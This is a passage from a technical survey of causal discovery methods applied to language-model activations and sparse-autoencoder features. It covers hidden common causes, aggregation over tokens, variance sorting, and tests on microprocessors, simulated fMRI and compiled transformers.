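Causal sufficiency fails when a table omits a common cause of two of its columns. Activation tables nearly always omit one, and this is easiest to see when all the columns come from one layer.

### Features in the same layer

An SAE computes all its features in parallel from one activation vector. Normally none of these features is an input to another, so overwriting one leaves the rest unchanged. Within one forward pass, this also holds across token positions, because attention in layer 8, for example, reads the output of layer 7. The true causal graph over features of one layer's output therefore has no arrows between them. If they are correlated, the cause is upstream or in the choice of prompts.

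Let U be an upstream variable that the table omits, and let F and G be two features of the same layer:

- F = 0.8U + noise
- G = 0.6U + noise

U and both noise terms are independent and have variance 1. (Real features are zero on most inputs, but linear equations keep the arithmetic simple.) The correlation of F and G is 0.32, which gives a z of about 10.5 with 1,000 prompts, so PC keeps the edge F–G. Because PC assumes causal sufficiency, the edge can only mean F → G or G → F, and both are false. With a small sparsity penalty, NOTEARS draws G → F with a weight near 0.35, because its squared error is 2.83 for G → F, 2.86 for F → G and 3.00 for no arrow. That weight implies that raising G by one unit raises F by 0.35, but the true change is zero. Several studies have nevertheless learned DAGs over features from a single layer.

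If U drives 50 features, conditioning on measured variables never makes any two of them independent, so with perfect information PC would return all 1,225 possible edges. On real samples it returns fewer, because its tests miss weak dependences. Suppose every feature has weight 0.8. Two features then have a correlation of 0.39, but their partial correlation given ten others is only 0.08, because those ten together account for most of the variation in U. With 1,000 prompts, PC misses a dependence that weak in about three tests out of ten, and it runs so many such tests that sampling error largely decides which edges remain. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) reports that PC and FCI tend to return graphs with too few edges in general. A sparse graph over one layer is therefore not evidence that its features lack common causes.

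### What FCI returns

Given only F and G, FCI returns an edge with a circle at each end, because two correlated columns contain no independence that could narrow down the possibilities.

Detecting the hidden cause requires one more variable for each feature, as in the earlier example with X, Y, Z and W. One is an earlier activation A that feeds F but has no connection to G, and the other is an earlier activation D that feeds G but has no connection to F. With both in the table, FCI correctly returns F ↔ G.

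Variables like A and D are hard to find among recorded activations, since most earlier features depend on the same text as F and G. A researcher can create them by randomly varying two properties of the prompts, one that affects only F and one that affects only G. The researcher can also use the model's architecture to forbid arrows between features in the same layer. FCI must then output F ↔ G even without variables like A and D, but the conclusion comes from knowledge of the model rather than from the data. In PC, forbidding both directions removes the edge and leaves the correlation unexplained.

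Measuring U would also work, because F and G are independent given U. But an SAE feature from an earlier layer is usually an imperfect copy of the relevant upstream variable. If the copy equals U plus an error with variance 0.25, the partial correlation of F and G given the copy is still 0.087, and with 1,000 prompts PC will usually keep the false edge. Glymour, Ramsey and Wang (2023), in *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*, count unobserved common causes and mismeasurement among PC's most serious limitations. Recording the whole upstream vector would capture U completely, but the vector also determines F and G, which brings back the problem of exact dependence.

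### Inferring the hidden variable

Some methods try to find the hidden variable. The oldest use *tetrad constraints*, equations among the covariances of four variables. If a hidden variable U drives four features with weights 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the covariance of any two features is the product of their weights. However the four features are split into two pairs, the product of the two pairs' covariances is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.096. The psychologist Charles Spearman used such equations a century ago to argue that one general ability lay behind scores on different mental tests.

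If the four features instead formed a causal chain, only two of the three products would generally be equal. If one feature drove the other three, all three products would be equal, but conditioning on that feature would make the other three independent. When the common cause is hidden, conditioning on measured features never makes the rest independent.

*Rank constraints* extend the idea to several hidden variables. If two groups of features are connected only through two hidden variables, the matrix of covariances between the groups has rank at most 2, however many features each group contains. So the rank can show how many hidden variables are needed to explain the covariances.

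Xie and colleagues introduced the *generalised independent noise* condition in 2020. Like LiNGAM, it relies on non-Gaussian noise. Let H be a third feature driven by U. The combination 0.6F − 0.8G cancels U, leaving only the noise of F and G, which is independent of H. Finding such a combination in the data is evidence that the hidden variable accounts for everything F and G share with H.

The condition can also identify the causal order of hidden variables. Suppose U causes a second hidden variable V, and each drives two features. If one feature of U and one feature of V are combined so that the result is uncorrelated with the other feature of U, the result is also independent of that feature. If they are instead combined so that the result is uncorrelated with the other feature of V, the result still depends on that feature. This difference identifies the direction as U → V.

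These methods assume linear relations and usually need, for each hidden variable, two or three features that depend on it alone. Features of one layer meet another common requirement, that the measured variables not cause each other. But each feature is computed from the whole activation vector, so it probably has many hidden causes. Thresholds can also mislead these methods. Suppose a hidden variable U takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and every feature has independent noise. Two features increase by one unit when U is above 0, and two others only when U is 2. The covariance is 2/9 between features of the same kind and 1/9 between features of different kinds, so the tetrad products are unequal, at 4/81 and 1/81. A method that assumes linearity would infer two hidden variables where there is one. This problem does not arise if U has only two values, because any response to a two-valued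 variable is linear.

### Text as a common cause

The common cause can also lie outside the model, in the text, as with the French and euro features, and the resulting correlation can be strong. Suppose that out of 10,000 passages, 500 contain the word "salt", 400 contain "pepper" and 300 contain both. If the words were unrelated, about 20 would contain both. Two features that only detect these words, each averaged over a passage or recorded as present or absent, will have a correlation of about 0.66. The model need not compute either feature from the other, because the words are already correlated in the text before the first layer runs.

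*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined SAE features that activate on a single vocabulary item and its variants. In GPT-2, 91% of these features were in the first layer, and they almost never fired together. How strongly such features correlate depends on what counts as a row. The salt and pepper features cannot both fire at the same token position, so their correlation is close to zero when each row is a token position. If each row is a passage, the correlation is strong and PC draws an edge.

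The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example in which an activation accurately predicts that a model will refuse a request, but only because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both the activation and the refusal.

One easy control is to learn a second graph from the words alone. If an edge appears in both graphs, patterns in the text can explain it, although a mechanism inside the model may also contribute. A stronger test is to write prompts in which "salt" and "pepper" occur independently, but the text will be less natural. Logs of real use add a selection problem because users decide what to send.

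### SAE features as variables

A causal graph depends on the variables chosen, and different choices can give different graphs that are all correct. Suppose an activation vector carries two quantities, S and T, and a later activation Y equals S. The graph over these variables has one arrow, S → Y. The same vector can also be described by P = S + T and Q = S − T. Then Y = (P + Q)/2, so the graph has two arrows, P → Y and Q → Y. Interventions confirm both graphs, because raising P by one unit while holding Q fixed raises Y by 0.5.

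An SAE is trained to favour sparse descriptions of the activations. Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse descriptions can reconstruct the activations about equally well, so a low training loss doesn't establish that the features are the units the model itself uses.

In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A feature for French text, for example, might become one for French news and another for French fiction. An arrow from "French" in the causal graph then becomes two arrows, and the new features are dependent because they exclude each other. It isn't obvious which dictionary size is right.

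In *absorption*, a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might not fire on "short" because the feature for "short" already includes that information. If a later activation Y detects the initial S, Y is then the sum of the general feature and the feature for "short". The causal graph now has two arrows into Y instead of one, and Y is again an exact function of other columns.

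Measured effects depend on the SAE too. Cho and colleagues analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of SAEs. Deleting a single-token feature significantly lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. But in matched comparisons on the same base model, deletion had lasting effects for only two of the families. For the third, LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank 96–98% of the time. The activation function did not explain this difference, so the likely reason is how each family was trained. A feature for the same word can therefore be important in one graph and nearly redundant in another.

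Researchers can instead look for variables by intervention. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 to add three numbers. They searched each layer for a 256-dimensional subspace that encoded a given quantity, such as the sum of the first two numbers. They tested each candidate by patching it and checking whether the answer changed as the hypothesis predicted. Up to layer 4, the model still represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, no single nontrivial hypothesis fitted all inputs. The researchers attribute this to the model representing different quantities for different inputs. If so, a table that pools all the inputs mixes data from several causal graphs, which violates PC's assumption of a single graph.

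### Averages over tokens

Prompts differ in length, so researchers often average each feature over token positions to get one row per prompt. Averaging can break the causal Markov condition even if the condition holds at every token.

Averaging variables over tokens can make PC keep a false edge. Suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, with no other connection. In prompts where X is 1, Y is 1 at every token. In prompts where X is 0, Y is 0 or 2 at each token, with equal probability. Z is 1 when Y is 2, and 0 otherwise. At any single token, X and Z are independent given Y. Now suppose we average Y and Z over two tokens and the average of Y is 1. If X is 1, Y was 1 at both tokens, so the average of Z is 0. If X is 0, Y was 0 at one token and 2 at the other, so the average of Z is 0.5. X and the average of Z are therefore dependent given the average of Y, so PC keeps an edge between them even though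 X affects Z only through Y.

Chu, Glymour and colleagues (2003), in *A statistical problem for inference to regulatory structure*, described how gene measurements that pool many cells can show different conditional independences from those within a single cell. *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data* (2026) adds that aggregation preserves conditional independences when the relations are linear, but generally not when they are nonlinear. SAE features and MLPs are nonlinear, so averaging their activations risks losing the conditional independences that causal discovery relies on.

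*Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* distinguishes two requirements. Any independence among the original vectors should also hold among the averages, and any independence among the averages should also hold among the original vectors. The example violates the first requirement. Using only the last token of each prompt avoids averaging, but it discards whatever the model computed only at earlier positions.

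### Competition between features

Some SAEs use a *top-k* rule, which keeps the k largest feature values and sets the rest to zero. If exactly k of n features fire on every input, one feature can fire only if another does not. When the features are otherwise interchangeable, the correlation between any two of them being active is −1/(n − 1), because the number of active features never varies. For ten features it is −0.11, which PC can detect with 1,000 prompts. For a dictionary of 32,768 features it is about −0.00003, which is negligible. However, two particular features can still have a strong negative correlation if one often displaces the other from the top k.

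Attention weights have the same property, since softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1. With three positions and interchangeable scores, any two weights have a correlation of −0.5 even if the scores behind them are independent. Each weight is also an exact function of the others.

Attention's softmax and the top-k rule in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) both make variables compete, but only the softmax is part of the model. Raising one position's attention score therefore causes the weights on the others to fall. The model never runs the SAE, so an edge created by the top-k rule reflects how the activations were measured, not an effect within the model. In both cases, recording the values before the competition avoids the dependence it creates, although those values may still share upstream causes.

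### Parts and wholes

An SAE's encoder computes each feature from the layer's activation vector, which suggests a causal arrow from the vector to the feature. But the SAE also describes the vector as a sum of its features, which suggests the reverse. Philosophers call the relation between a whole and its parts *constitution* and distinguish it from causation. Changing a feature inside the vector changes the vector in the same act, rather than causing it to change later.

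In 2017 the philosopher Alexander Gebharter proposed using PC to discover which parts constitute a whole. He argued that a complete set of parts behaves statistically like a set of deterministic direct causes of the whole. A researcher could therefore run PC on parts and wholes together, then use knowledge of which parts belong to which wholes to tell causal edges from constitutive ones. He saw that exact dependence would be a problem and suggested limiting each table to two levels, a whole and its immediate parts.

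Casini and Baumgartner reply that this limit does not help, because the problem arises even in their amplifier example, which has only two levels. In their simulations, PC drew the arrow from the first transistor's gain to the total in 76.4% of cases. For the second transistor, it drew the arrow in that direction in only 13.5% of cases and backwards in 25.9%, although both gains were equally parts of the total. They also argue against leaving out some of the parts to avoid exact dependence. A part usually affects other variables as well as helping to make up the whole, so omitting it amounts to omitting a common cause.

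Glymour, Ramsey and Wang defend PC. They prove that it finds the parts of a whole under certain conditions, chiefly that each part is independent of some other part and that there are no unmeasured common causes. In a simulation with five independent parts and 1,000 cases, it found all five. They also report that a modified PC was used successfully to infer the minerals in rocks from reflected light. Each row of the data was a frequency, and each column was a known mineral or the unknown rock. On 15 of 20 samples from the Mojave desert, PC agreed with experts about whether carbonates were present. As for the amplifier, they accept that adding a variable that is a function of others can make PC fail, and they advise against doing so.

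The advice is easier to follow for a transformer than for a brain, because researchers know which columns they computed from which. For example, they can leave out a layer's norm if they include all the features that determine it. But some parts will still be missing, because an SAE reconstructs the vector only approximately and a table holds only a small selection of the SAE's features. Whatever is left out can affect several later columns. In the mineral example, PC found what the rocks contained. The equivalent for a model would be finding which features make up a vector, which would not show how the model computes with them.

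### When hidden variables are identifiable

In *causal representation learning*, researchers try to recover the variables and their graph together. They usually assume that hidden variables c produce the observations x through an unknown function g, so x = g(c). The variables are *identifiable* if every solution that fits the data gives the same ones, apart from harmless differences such as order and scale. Without further assumptions, the variables cannot be identified. If an encoder and decoder reconstruct the data, inserting any invertible mixing after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder changes the variables but not the reconstruction, as with S, T, P and Q.

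According to Joshi and colleagues, identifying both the variables and their causal structure typically requires data from several interventions on the hidden variables themselves. They describe a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts, and provably recovers those concepts up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it can't separate them, however many pairs there are.

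*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to recover only chosen concepts rather than every hidden variable. It defines a simple concept as a direction in the hidden space. The method uses one general dataset and others filtered, with some noise, for particular values of the concepts. Under mild assumptions, including that g never maps two hidden states to the same observation, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts. Most earlier guarantees need about as many datasets as the hidden space has dimensions. For ten concepts in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the method needs 12 datasets instead of about 4,096.

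The saving makes the result less useful for causal discovery, because the theorem identifies the value of each concept, up to shifts and rescaling, but not which concepts cause which. A researcher would still have to run something like FCI on the recovered concepts and rely on its assumptions. Filtering texts for a concept is also not an intervention, since texts about cooking differ from other texts in many ways besides their topic.

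### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about a model's internals using Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*, which has three rungs: observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their main example is refusal. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply where it should refuse.)

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: an activation predicts refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
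| Intervention: replacing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: on one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have produced a refusal | The change would have caused refusal in that forward pass | The change will work on other prompts |

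A causal graph learned from activations makes claims about the effects of interventions, but the data behind it contain only associations. Inferring those effects from the data requires assumptions such as faithfulness and causal sufficiency, so a study without a sound case for them has shown only associations.

Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interventions can miss a cause when another cause is sufficient by itself, as with backup heads. He adds that dependence in networks is generally not transitive. If A raises B from 1 to 2, and C fires whenever B is above 0, then A affects B and B can affect C, but A makes no difference to C. A path between two variables in a correct causal graph therefore doesn't guarantee that the first affects the second.

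Counterfactual claims, the ladder's top rung, are easier to check for language models than in medicine. A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher with the weights can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, and a forward pass has no noise that could differ between the runs. It remains uncertain what the same change would do on prompts nobody has run, and whether "refusal" is the right name for what changed. Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but the abstract of the version listed for ICML describes counterfactuals as predictions of behaviour on unseen examples, which is a different question from what would have happened on a given prompt.

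Joshi and colleagues also audited 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that 53.5% used language that could suggest more than the method supports. This figure is rough because a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the main annotations, the sample was not formally stratified, and hedged claims counted as unhedged. Treating conventional wording such as "the circuit" more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. Seven language models repeated the classification with only moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues say that the result concerns wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

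Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found no section devoted to identification assumptions in any of ten papers they chose. Two human coders also found none in a set of 30 papers, although some of the other counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, stress-test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed.

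Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs this theory. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. By that standard, a learned graph would be useful if it predicted the results of new interventions, whatever its variables meant. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if researchers can rule out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere.

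## Tests on systems whose mechanism is known

There are many theoretical reasons why causal discovery could fail on a language model, but they don't show how often it fails. To measure that, researchers need a system whose true causal graph they already know. They have used simulated graphs, a computer chip, simulated brain scans, and transformers compiled from written programs. Later sections cover two methods that were tested in a similar way, a temporal method on synthetic data and FCI on simulated shapes.

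### Sorting by variance

In the usual benchmark, a researcher generates data from a random causal graph with random weights, then compares the graph learned from the data with the true one. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the variances in such data reveal much of the true graph. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to rise along the causal order.

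Take a chain with weights typical of these benchmarks and noise of variance 1:

- A = noise
- B = 1.5A + noise
- C = 1.2B + noise

The variances are 1, 3.25 and 5.68. Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on all those before it, dropping weak predictors. Here the order is A, B, C. Regressing B on A gives a weight of 1.5, and regressing C on A and B gives 0 for A and 1.2 for B. The algorithm has recovered the true graph, including the directions of the arrows, which no independence test could determine.

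If someone records A in smaller units, so that its values are ten times larger and its variance is 100, the order becomes B, C, A. The same algorithm then returns A ← B → C, although the mechanism has not changed.

The same pattern explains why NOTEARS depends on the units of measurement, as the first section showed. For A and B alone, the error is 2.00 for A → B and 3.56 for B → A. In general, if B = wA + noise, the direction with the lower error is the right one exactly when B has more variance than A, which means

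(1 − w²) × Var(noise of A) < Var(noise of B)

Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that end in a variable with more variance than the one they start from. It is 1 in the chain above, and a value of 0.5 would mean variance gives no information about the order. Their simulations, which resemble those in many earlier papers, draw weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Two thirds of these weights exceed 1 in size, which is enough to make the effect vary more than its cause if no other path connects the two. Average varsortability was above 0.94 in these graphs and above 0.71 in common nonlinear benchmarks.

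On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a related method that maximises a likelihood. When Reisach and colleagues standardised every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM recovered even the right equivalence class. The researchers did not expect rescaling to affect PC or the version of GES they used. On the protein measurements from the first section, varsortability was only 0.57, and the methods did not show the consistent ranking seen in simulations.

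Standardising a benchmark does not remove every clue to the causal order. In the chain above, the correlation rises from 0.83 between A and B to 0.91 between B and C, because the inherited variance grows while the noise stays the same size. Reisach and colleagues show that orienting a chain in the direction of rising correlations beats chance even on standardised data. The rule is not reliable, and would pick the wrong direction in the first section's chain, where the weights are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlations fall from 0.62 to 0.54. In 2023 Reisach and other colleagues reported that the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain also tends to rise along the causal order. Rescaling does not change that share.

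### Scale in the residual stream

In a transformer, as in these benchmarks, variance tends to increase along the causal order. If R is an entry of the residual stream and M is what a layer adds to it, the variance afterwards is Var(R) + Var(M) + 2Cov(R, M). This is larger than Var(R) unless 2Cov(R, M) is negative enough to cancel Var(M), and in practice the stream's values usually grow in magnitude with depth. Sorting activations by variance would therefore tend to recover the order of the layers, which the researcher already knows.

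A method that uses scale can then return false arrows that look plausible. Suppose a variable U that the table omits drives a feature F in layer 3 and a feature G in layer 9:

- F = U + noise
- G = 2U + noise

F has no effect on G. When U and both noise terms have variance 1, the squared error is 7 with no arrow, 6.2 for G → F and 5 for F → G. NOTEARS with a small sparsity penalty draws F → G, which agrees with the layer order but is false. So if most arrows in a learned graph point from earlier layers to later ones, that is not evidence that the arrows are real.

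After the researcher standardises the data, F → G and G → F tie at 1.6. The researcher can break the tie by forbidding backward arrows, but NOTEARS still returns the false arrow F → G.

Rescaling also changes which arrows NOTEARS keeps, because it deletes weights below a threshold, often 0.3. If X has a standard deviation of 10 and Y = 0.1X + noise, the raw weight of 0.1 falls below the threshold, although X accounts for half the variance of Y. After standardising, the weight is 0.71 and the arrow stays. Reisach and colleagues add that the sparsity penalty needs variables on comparable scales. Raw scale is a further problem for activations because most transformers normalise the residual stream before passing it to each component, so a component responds mainly to relative sizes. The safer procedure is to standardise the columns, take the arrows' directions from the layer order, and check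 whether the arrows change on raw data.

### A microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand this chip completely. Like a forward pass, it is deterministic, and a researcher can record or change any part of it. The simulation tracked 3,510 transistors while the chip started the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

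One of the methods was Granger causality, which draws an arrow from X to Y if the pasts of X and Y together predict Y better than the past of Y alone. Jonas and Kording averaged transistor activity over five regions of the chip: two parts of the instruction decoder, the status bits, the registers, and the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. They ran the analysis separately for each game, conditioning on the other regions.

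Some of the arrows were right, such as those from the decoder to the status bits and from the registers to the accumulator. But in *Donkey Kong* the method connected the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. In *Pitfall* it found no arrow from the accumulator to the registers, although the accumulator does affect them. Jonas and Kording judged individual arrows and did not calculate an error rate, so the study shows that both kinds of error occur but not how common they are.

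Interventions were hard to interpret too. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. This stopped all three games for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, and only one game for 186. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, so calling some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors" would misdescribe what they do, even though the measured effect is real. Ablating an attention head on one task carries the same risk. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single operation, which for a language model would correspond to prompts built around one narrow task.

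Granger causality can also fail because a system is robust. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses work by Kispersky and colleagues in which the method failed because of the mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working under disturbance. Self-repair in transformers could cause a similar failure.

### Simulated brain scans

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity and gives one time series per brain region. *Network modelling methods for FMRI* (Smith and colleagues, 2011) introduced the standard test of causal discovery on such data. Its data cover 28 simulations with 50 subjects each and are available from the FMRIB Analysis Group's *NetSim* page.

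*Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) describes the simulator. Every region receives its own random on-and-off input and passes activity to others with a delay of about 50 milliseconds. The simulator then blurs the signals with a model of blood flow and adds measurement noise. A ten-minute scan with one measurement every three seconds gives 200 time points.

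Smith and colleagues scored methods separately on finding which regions are connected and on finding the direction of each connection. On good data, several methods were sensitive at finding connections, including partial correlation and several Bayes net methods, the family to which PC and GES belong. Directions were much harder to find. Patel's τ, which compares how often each region is active when the other is, did reasonably well, while methods based on time lags, such as Granger causality, did very poorly. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues summarise the result more bluntly, saying that none of the tested methods was useful for finding directions.

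The methods were less accurate on larger networks. *Initial Validation for the Estimation of Resting-State fMRI Effective Connectivity* (2016) used four of the simulations, with 5, 10, 15 and 50 regions, and gave each method the constraint that connections run only one way. Between the 5-region and 50-region networks, the paper's accuracy score fell from 0.53 to 0.37 for Patel's τ, from 0.44 to 0.13 for Granger causality and from 0.37 to 0.12 for LiNGAM.

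Poor performance on directions matters less for activations, because the layer order supplies the directions. But the good results on connections may not carry over to activations. Each simulated region has its own independent input, which acts as the noise term that PC needs, and activations have no such input.

The choice of variables mattered more than any other complication that Smith and colleagues tried, and the damage was extreme when the regions in the data did not match those in the simulation. In *The impact of hemodynamic variability and signal mixing*, Bielczyk, Llera and colleagues (2017) reversed one connection in a four-region network and tested whether a classifier could use the correlations between regions to tell the two versions apart. Signal mixing hid the difference, but slow blood flow alone did not. A neuron or SAE feature that combines several quantities could do similar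 damage in an activation table.

Later work improved on Smith and colleagues' 2011 results for directions. Ramsey, Hanson and Glymour (2011), in *Multi-subject search correctly identifies causal connections and most causal directions*, pooled data from several subjects and used the non-Gaussian shape of the signals to orient the connections. In most of the simulations, more than 90% of the directions they reported were right, and they recovered more than 80% of the true ones. They say the larger sample was not the only reason for the improvement. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues point out that Smith and colleagues had filtered out much of the non-Gaussianity that such methods rely on. This filtering therefore caused part of the original failure.

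The highest scores on these simulations need careful interpretation. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits a graph and a differential equation together to predict how the signals develop. Its average AUROC over 27 of the simulations was 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a true arrow receives a higher score than an absent one, so 0.5 is chance.

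A method can have a high AUROC even if it can't tell which way connections run. Suppose there are 50 regions, and so 2,450 possible arrows, with 60 one-way connections. A method that finds every connection but scores both directions equally ties the true arrows with their reversals, which are only 60 of the 2,390 absent arrows. Its AUROC is 1 − 0.5 × 60/2,390, or about 0.99. But only half of its top 120 arrows are right, so its area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of reported arrows that are true, is about 0.5. Sun and colleagues report 0.90 for this area, so their method must get most directions right.

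A simulation can also favour one method over others. The review *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* points out that Smith's simulator uses the same equations as dynamic causal modelling, which makes it hard to compare that method fairly with others. In *Network discovery with DCM*, dynamic causal modelling chose the right graph in all 200 of its own simulations.

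Scale may also affect newer comparisons. *On The Causal Network Of Face-selective Regions In Human Brain* (2025) tested three methods on 50 synthetic fMRI datasets, keeping the ten largest weights from each. DAGMA found 91% of the true connections, GOLEM 46% and Granger causality 12%. Linear DAGMA normally minimises squared error, as NOTEARS does, so comparing results on raw and standardised data would show how much of DAGMA's lead depends on scale.

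### Transformers compiled from programs

Transformers built with Tracr are a closer test case for language models than brain simulations or chips. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which variables the network computes and which later steps use them.

In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) used compiled transformers to check a method they call causal discovery. They look for operations inside a model, such as retrieving a value from a table, and test them by overwriting activations and letting the model continue. Unlike PC, the method does not infer a graph from independences.

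Chen and colleagues first tested transformers that each rearranged a sequence by copying tokens from one position to another, following a rule such as reversing the sequence or shifting it by two places. There were 12 instances of six rules, and some instances of the same rule computed the sequence length in different ways. For all 66 pairs of instances, they correctly determined whether both followed the same rule. To do this, they fitted a linear map from the activations before the operation to those after it, then compared one map shared by the pair with two separate maps. Sharing a map added no error when the rules were the same and at least 0.27 when they differed.

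A classifier based on which attention heads the instances shared got only 33 of the 66 pairs right. This is a weak baseline, because three of the rules appeared only once, so at most 12 pairs could match and always answering "different" would have scored at least 54. This first test compared recorded activations at chosen points and did not depend on an intervention. It shows that observation can be enough to identify what an operation does once the researcher knows where it begins and ends, an easier task than finding the graph.

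A second test did require an intervention. Chen and colleagues built two transformers with identical behaviour that both compute a variable z and an exact copy of it. The later layers read z in the first transformer and the copy in the second. Overwriting z alone produced the target outcome in 64 of 64 cases in the first transformer and in 0 of 64 in the second.

No observational algorithm could distinguish these two models, because they produce identical records of z, its copy and the output. PC, FCI, GES and NOTEARS would each return the same answer for both models, however many rows the table had. As with X and X′ in the earlier example, PC would remove the edges connecting the output to z and its copy.

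Chen and colleagues also applied their method to pretrained models, which have no known program to compare with. In one experiment, a model had to find Alice's job in one table and, in a separate run, Bob's city in another. When they copied an intermediate activation from the first run into the second, the model answered with Alice's city from the second table, so the activation had specified which record to read rather than the answer itself. The copied activation had this effect every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B, and in 83% of cases in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, they also linked three operations found on separate tasks (retrieving, adding and comparing) and got 81% of answers right on a new task. All of these tasks were highly structured, and the set of operations was small.

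None of the studies above ran PC, FCI, GES or NOTEARS on the activations of a compiled transformer. In *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers*, Roy and Karmakar (2026) set a transformer's weights by hand so that its forward pass carries out a NOTEARS-style search, but the search uses data in the prompt rather than the transformer's own activations. The transformer reproduces the solver's results, including its mistakes.

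A transformer whose mechanism is known exactly could serve as a test case. One such transformer stores a candidate graph and a number that controls the penalty on cycles. When the candidate graph has no cycles, the number does not affect the next graph. A researcher who recorded only such cases would find no association between the number and the next graph, even though the transformer uses the number when the candidate graph has cycles.

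Simple compiled programs are likely to be hard for the PC algorithm because their variables can determine one another exactly. For example, a program that reverses a sequence of length ℓ, with positions counted from 0, copies the token at position j = ℓ − 1 − i to output position i. If i is fixed, ℓ and j differ only by a constant, so each determines the other. If the table pools all positions, any two of i, ℓ and j determine the third. Failure on such a program would mostly confirm what the theory already predicts.

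A more informative program would have each step also read a fresh random token, which would act as the noise term that the algorithms assume. Researchers could then remove the random tokens one at a time to see when PC begins to fail, or leave out a common cause to test FCI.

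## Graphs learned from activations and scored without intervening on the model

Several groups have learned graphs from the activations of pretrained language models, which, unlike compiled models, come with no program to compare the graphs with. The groups judged their results by scores that need no experiment on the model, such as how well the graph fits the data, how clearly an expected arrow stands out, or whether people can make sense of the features.

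### Features that depend on earlier features

An ordinary SAE treats every token separately and records no relations among its features. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn the features and their graph together. They assume that one layer's activation vector x at token t is a linear mixture of hidden features z, and that each feature depends linearly on others:

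x_t = g(z_t)

z_(t,i) = Σ B_(i,j,τ) z_(t−τ,j) + Σ M_(i,j) z_(t,j) + ε_(t,i)

The coefficients B give the effects of features τ tokens earlier, and the coefficients M give the effects within the same token. The noise ε is independent across features and tokens. Every nonzero coefficient is an arrow, and the arrows within a token cannot form a cycle.

The method fits the model by training a linear autoencoder to minimise the reconstruction error, the average absolute size of the noise terms, and a penalty on the sizes of B and M. Song and colleagues assume Laplace noise because Gaussian noise looks the same after any rotation of the features, which would make it impossible to tell which features are the right ones.

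They prove that with unlimited data, the sparsest model that reproduces the distribution has the right features, up to order and scale, if three conditions hold:

- Given the past, the features have a smooth joint density that is positive everywhere.
- Earlier features change the distribution of later ones in sufficiently many different ways.
- In the undirected network of direct dependences, no feature has a neighbour that is also linked to all of its other neighbours.

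The graph is identifiable too if any two features linked within a token have different sets of parents at earlier tokens.

A language model can't satisfy the first condition exactly. There are finitely many texts of a given length and each produces one activation vector, so the features have no density. The noise is a more practical problem. A forward pass is deterministic, so ε has to represent whatever information the new token adds. The word "Paris" can activate features for France, cities and capitals at once, which makes their noise terms dependent. The fitted model is likely to represent that dependence as arrows between features at the same token.

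The linear mixture has some theoretical support. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) argues that a language model's representations are approximately linear mixtures of the log-probabilities of properties of the text, such as its tense or topic, given the context. But if so, the recovered variables describe the text, and a graph over them may describe how texts are put together.

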